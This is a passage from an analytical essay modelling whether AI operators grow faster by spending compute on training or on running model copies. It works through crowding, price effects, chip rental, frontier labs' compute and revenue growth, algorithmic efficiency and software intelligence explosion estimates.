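If the sum is exactly one, growth is exponential in the long run. If it is below one, growth slows over time, though less than with copies alone.

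Crowding hurts the operator that only runs copies more than the one that also trains. With $\lambda = 0.6$ and $c = 1$, the operator that splits its compute evenly between the two uses takes the lead at about $t = 1.4$ instead of 2.2, and at $t = 3$ it has 23 chips to the other's 7. Moving half the copies off a crowded project reduces its output by only about a third, so the operator gives up less output by training.

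Most estimates of $c$ lie between 0.5 and 2, and estimates of $\lambda$ from evidence on teams lie between about 0.5 and 0.7, so the condition usually holds, though only just at the low end. But it applies only if training makes each copy more productive without adding to the crowding. If a better model is only equivalent to more copies of the old one, output is $(I\,T^c)^\lambda$ and growth accelerates only if $\lambda(1+c)$ exceeds one. With $\lambda = 0.6$ and $c = 0.5$, the first condition holds and the second fails. Training that adds new skills is therefore more likely to accelerate growth than training that only lets more copies run on the same compute.

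Falling prices lower both exponents because they reduce the income from all the operator's work. In the earlier example, doubling output forced the operator to cut its price by 20%, so revenue rose by a factor of 1.6. If every doubling had the same effect, revenue would grow as output to the power 0.68. With $\lambda = 1$ before the price effect, the exponents on $I$ and $T$ would add up to 1.36 at $c = 1$ and to 1.02 at $c = 0.5$. If each doubling instead cut the price by 30%, the sum at $c = 1$ would be just under one and growth would no longer accelerate.

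Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that the cost of compute is falling steeply while use grows even faster, so total spending keeps rising. This suggests that the price effect has been fairly mild. But better models and new customers also raised demand, so the price cuts explain only part of the growth in use.

The price effect could be much larger for an operator that only copies. GATE treats the economy's tasks as complements, so plenty of one kind of work cannot make up for a shortage of another. Suppose AI can do half of all tasks, people do the other half, and there is ten times as much AI labour as human labour. By GATE's formula, with an elasticity of substitution of one half, extra copies could raise the combined output of AI and human labour by at most 10%, however many were added. Training a model that could do 60% of tasks would raise that output by 40% without adding copies,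 because people could concentrate on the remaining 40% of tasks.

Returns to training may also be weaker than the worked case assumes. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) argues that exponentially growing compute brings diminishing improvements in test loss and benchmark scores, and that the same applies to inference compute if it can replace training compute. Replacing $T$ in the worked case with $1 + \ln T$ keeps the gain from the first bit of training the same but makes later gains much smaller. The even split then does not overtake until about $t = 3.3$, and growth still accelerates but never becomes infinite. It remains unclear whether income rises in line with benchmark scores or faster, as the reply to Ord's scaling paradox suggests.

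### Delays and ceilings

If training compute takes one unit of time to have any effect, the even split overtakes copies at about $t = 3.9$, when the operator that only runs copies has nearly 50 times its original chips. The delay also prevents the divergence, since growth at any moment depends on training done a full unit earlier. The delay matters more the longer it is relative to the time a chip takes to earn back its price. A three-month training run matters little if that takes two years, but a great deal if it takes four months.

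If training stops helping beyond some point, growth stops accelerating, but the operator that trained keeps its advantage. Suppose that in the worked case, without the delay, training stops helping once $T$ reaches 2. The operator with the even split reaches that point at $t = 1.3$, with 2.5 chips to its rival's 3.6. It then moves every chip to running copies, each of which does twice as much work as before. From then on both operators grow exponentially, but the one that trained grows faster. It overtakes its rival at about $t = 1.7$, and at $t = 3$ it has 77 chips to the rival's 20.

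This operator overtakes sooner than the one that never stops training, so the choice of when to stop matters. The return on training comes from the work that copies do afterwards. An operator that has to repay a loan on a fixed date should therefore stop training some time before then and use all its chips to earn money. The same applies if it expects a competitor to release a better model for free.

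### An operator that rents scattered chips

The loop equations describe an operator that owns its chips, but one that rents has to pay for them every month. Suppose each dollar of inference compute brings in $1.50 of revenue, about the ratio OpenAI had with GPT-5, and there are no other costs. If the operator only runs copies, it can rent 50% more chips the next month, as long as it can find enough customers. If it uses a third of its chips for training, its revenue just covers the rent on all of them. If it splits them evenly between training and running copies, it takes in 75 cents for every dollar of rent, so it has to shrink or find investors.

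An even bigger obstacle is that the operator has little compute compared with what it took to train the model. Suppose it runs an open-weight model whose training took 100 times as much compute as its own chips deliver in one unit of time. Its training then improves the model a hundred times more slowly than in the worked case. Even if it owned its chips, splitting its compute evenly between training and copies from the start would not overtake running only copies until about $t = 10.5$. By then, an operator that only runs copies would have grown nearly 40,000-fold, which few markets could absorb.

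The operator would do much better to run only copies at first. At $t = 4.6$ it would have 100 times as many chips, putting it where the operator in the worked case began. If it then divided them equally between the two uses, it would overtake, at about $t = 6.8$, a rival that still ran only copies. In the simple model, this order is best for any operator that starts small compared with its model.

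Specialised training is an exception, because a little reinforcement learning can improve a model a lot on one kind of work. The operator would have enough compute for this long before it had enough for pretraining, though its chips would have to be close enough together for training.

If other developers keep releasing open models, $T$ rises even when $q$ is zero, and an operator that never trains models can still grow at an accelerating rate. But its competitors can download the same weights, so prices are likely to fall as quickly as the models improve.

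### A frontier developer

A frontier developer has so many chips that a better model improves a huge amount of work. It can also raise money to train a model before its copies have earned enough to cover the cost. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, or 10–15% of the world's working AI compute. OpenAI's compute had been growing about fourfold a year, while the world's stock roughly tripled in 2025.

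OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute, and so far they have outbid other users for it. This can't go on for long. If two developers with a combined share of 20% kept growing fourfold a year while the world's compute grew threefold, they would have about 80% of all AI compute within five years. After that, their compute could grow only as fast as chip makers increased output. According to Epoch AI, investment in chips and data centres would then have to more than double every year to sustain fourfold growth, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027.

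At that point, extra revenue would no longer buy a proportional number of chips. Part of it would only push up the price, and by May 2026 rental prices had already risen about 30% that year. The first equation of the loop would no longer hold, because $K$ would depend more on the world's chip factories than on the developer's income. The developer could add copies only by taking chips from training or from a competitor. It could still increase what each chip produces, which would make training and research more valuable.

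Money spent on chips also pays for research into better ones. 80,000 Hours calculates from past data that each doubling of investment in chips has led to about five times as much computing power. This could strengthen the loop considerably, but it would take years, and every buyer of chips would benefit, including the developer's competitors.

### What compute and revenue growth show

80,000 Hours thinks the loop may already be visible, because frontier companies' compute grows about 3–4 times a year and their revenue about 4–5 times. Suppose revenue grows as total compute to the power $s$. Then

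$$s = \frac{\ln(\text{growth in revenue})}{\ln(\text{growth in compute})}.$$

The quoted ranges give values of $s$ between 1.0 and 1.5, and any value above one would mean increasing returns. But if output is $I \times T^c$ with $c = 1$ and prices are constant, $s$ should be about 2, and a company's revenue would grow about twelvefold if its compute grew 3.5-fold. Either $c$ is only about 0.2 for paid work, or falling prices and limited demand cancel much of the gain.

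OpenAI's own figures look worse for the loop. Friar measured compute by electrical power, which roughly tripled each year along with revenue. But newer chips do more computation per watt. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 100,000 H100s at the end of 2023, 400,000 a year later, and 1.7 million a year after that. Its revenue therefore grew more slowly than its computing capacity.

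Including Anthropic changes the result again. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) found that OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue grew 3.1-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. In the first eight months of 2026, it rose from $30 billion to $105 billion a year, a growth rate of 7.5-fold a year. The table uses an assumed growth rate of about fourfold a year for their combined compute, in line with the estimates for OpenAI and forecasts for both companies in 2026.

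| | Growth in compute | Growth in revenue | $s$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | 4-fold | 3-fold | 0.8 |
| OpenAI, 2025 | 4.3-fold | 3.3-fold | 0.8 |
| Both companies, 2024 | about 4-fold | 3.1-fold | 0.8 |
| Both companies, 2025 | about 4-fold | 4.7-fold | 1.1 |
| Both companies, 2026, yearly rate | about 4-fold | 7.5-fold | 1.5 |

You and Bye connect the 2026 jump with coding agents, which became good enough for much more work in late 2025, around the release of Opus 4.5. If that's right, it favors using compute for training, since more copies of the previous model would not have attracted the same customers. But it also suggests that revenue grows in bursts when models pass some threshold of usefulness, and a smooth function like $T^c$ describes that pattern badly. ChatGPT produced a similar burst in 2023, after which OpenAI's growth slowed to threefold.

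These figures can't establish the size of $c$, or even that the loop exists. In the loop, earnings pay for the chips, but investors paid for many of the chips counted here. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic projected in December 2025 that it would lose $5.2 billion that year on revenue of $4.5 billion, and that was its optimistic projection. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) notes that the largest developers' plans cost far more than their current profits. *The finances of AI*, also from Epoch AI, reports that in June 2026, five of the largest cloud companies building the data centres were on course, by the third quarter, to invest more than their operations brought in. If investors expect revenue to grow and buy chips in advance, compute and revenue will rise together whether or not one causes the other.

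Customers also take time to adopt a new technology. You and Bye expect revenue would keep rising for a while even if models stopped improving, so some of the growth in 2026 may come from models trained much earlier. Accounting differences also exaggerate the combined growth of Anthropic and OpenAI. When customers buy through a cloud company, Anthropic counts the full price as revenue while OpenAI counts only the part it keeps, so the total rises when Anthropic gains market share.

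A shortage of chips could hide strong returns. The Decoder's *OpenAI says it could have grown even faster* reports that Friar believes more compute would have brought in more revenue. Developers' usage limits make that plausible, but Friar was also making a case for investing in OpenAI. Separating the effect of more chips from that of a changed model would require knowing how much revenue rose when a developer made each change without the other.

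### How better algorithms change the comparison

Training and inference methods improve at the same time as compute grows, and the two kinds of improvement help different operators. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) therefore tracks training efficiency, $A_T$, separately from inference efficiency, $A_I$. If we add both to the output formula, it becomes

$$\text{output} = (A_I\,I) \times (A_T\,T)^c.$$

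Doubling $A_I$ lets the same chips do twice as much work, and an operator that never trains benefits as soon as it installs the new software. Doubling $A_T$ raises output by a factor of $2^c$, but only after another training run. If an operator kept getting better serving software for free, its growth would accelerate even if it only ran copies.

Serving improvements can be large. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The difference presumably reflects both better software and chips better suited to long jobs, so an operator with older chips would get only part of the gain. In GATE, software improvements raise the output of every chip already in use, while hardware improvements help only as operators buy new chips. An operator with a large stock of chips therefore has the most to gain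 from software research.

GATE also separates what a model can do from how much of it an operator can run. It measures a system's ability by

$$C_T \times \iota^{1/m},$$

where $C_T$ is the compute used in the largest training run, adjusted for better algorithms, and $\iota$ is how much extra inference the system uses on a hard task. The constant $m$ is the exchange rate under another name, and GATE takes it to be between one and two. With $m = 2$, using 100 times the inference on a task makes a model trained on $10^{30}$ FLOP as capable as one trained on $10^{31}$. GATE sets a maximum for $\iota$, and beyond it only a larger training run can bring a task within reach. For tasks within reach, more inference compute means more digital workers.

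This structure favours training at first. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) reads GATE's standard forecast as putting about 90% of compute into training in both 2024 and 2025, far more than OpenAI's actual share in 2025. Part of the difference may be that GATE counts experiments as training. But GATE also assumes a single planner who maximises the value of consumption over the very long run. The planner has no short-term expenses to cover and no competitors to copy its models, so it can wait for the benefits of training. A company facing either pressure should put a smaller share of its compute into training than GATE's planner does.

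Better algorithms could also keep a feedback loop going without new chips, as in the software intelligence explosion that Davidson simulated. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Davidson examine whether progress would keep speeding up, given that each improvement is harder to find than the last.

Their example starts with one AI researcher who writes one paper a month. The first two papers double the software's efficiency, so the same chips can then run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes 18, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows down. If each doubling instead takes only 50% more papers than the last, the second takes 1.5 months and the third about 1.1. Each doubling then takes three quarters as long as the one before, so an infinite series of them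 would take eight months in total.

Eth and Davidson summarise this race in a number $r$, the number of times software doubles when the total research done so far doubles. Progress accelerates if $r$ is above one, so $r$ has much the same role here as $\lambda + c$ in the loop with chips. Eth and Davidson estimate $r$ at roughly 1 to 4, based on past progress in image recognition and other fields. But those researchers had more computing power every year. For fixed hardware, Eth and Davidson lower the estimate to between 0.5 and 2, so progress may or may not accelerate.

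Which use makes growth compound faster depends largely on how much AI research relies on experiments. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models algorithms as improving only as fast as research compute allows. If the growth of research compute halves, so does the growth in the length of tasks that AI can complete. On this view, an operator that moves chips from experiments to customers loses future algorithms as well as future training. Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms reduce the compute that experiments need, and that AI researchers could learn more from small trials. Both effects would ease the limit on progress, but nobody knows by how much.

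*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes an experiment in which current AI agents tried to make a small language model called NanoGPT train faster. They found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars of inference per run. Returns to spending on human researchers fell much more slowly. The paper compares the agents to people who pick the lowest apples on a tree and soon run out of fruit they can reach.

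Developers are still using more and more agents in research. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, has recently been doubling about every month. Much of that work may be routine programming, where extra copies get a lot more done. But if research agents run out of ideas as quickly as they did with NanoGPT, a developer will get more discoveries by training a better model than by running more copies of its current one.
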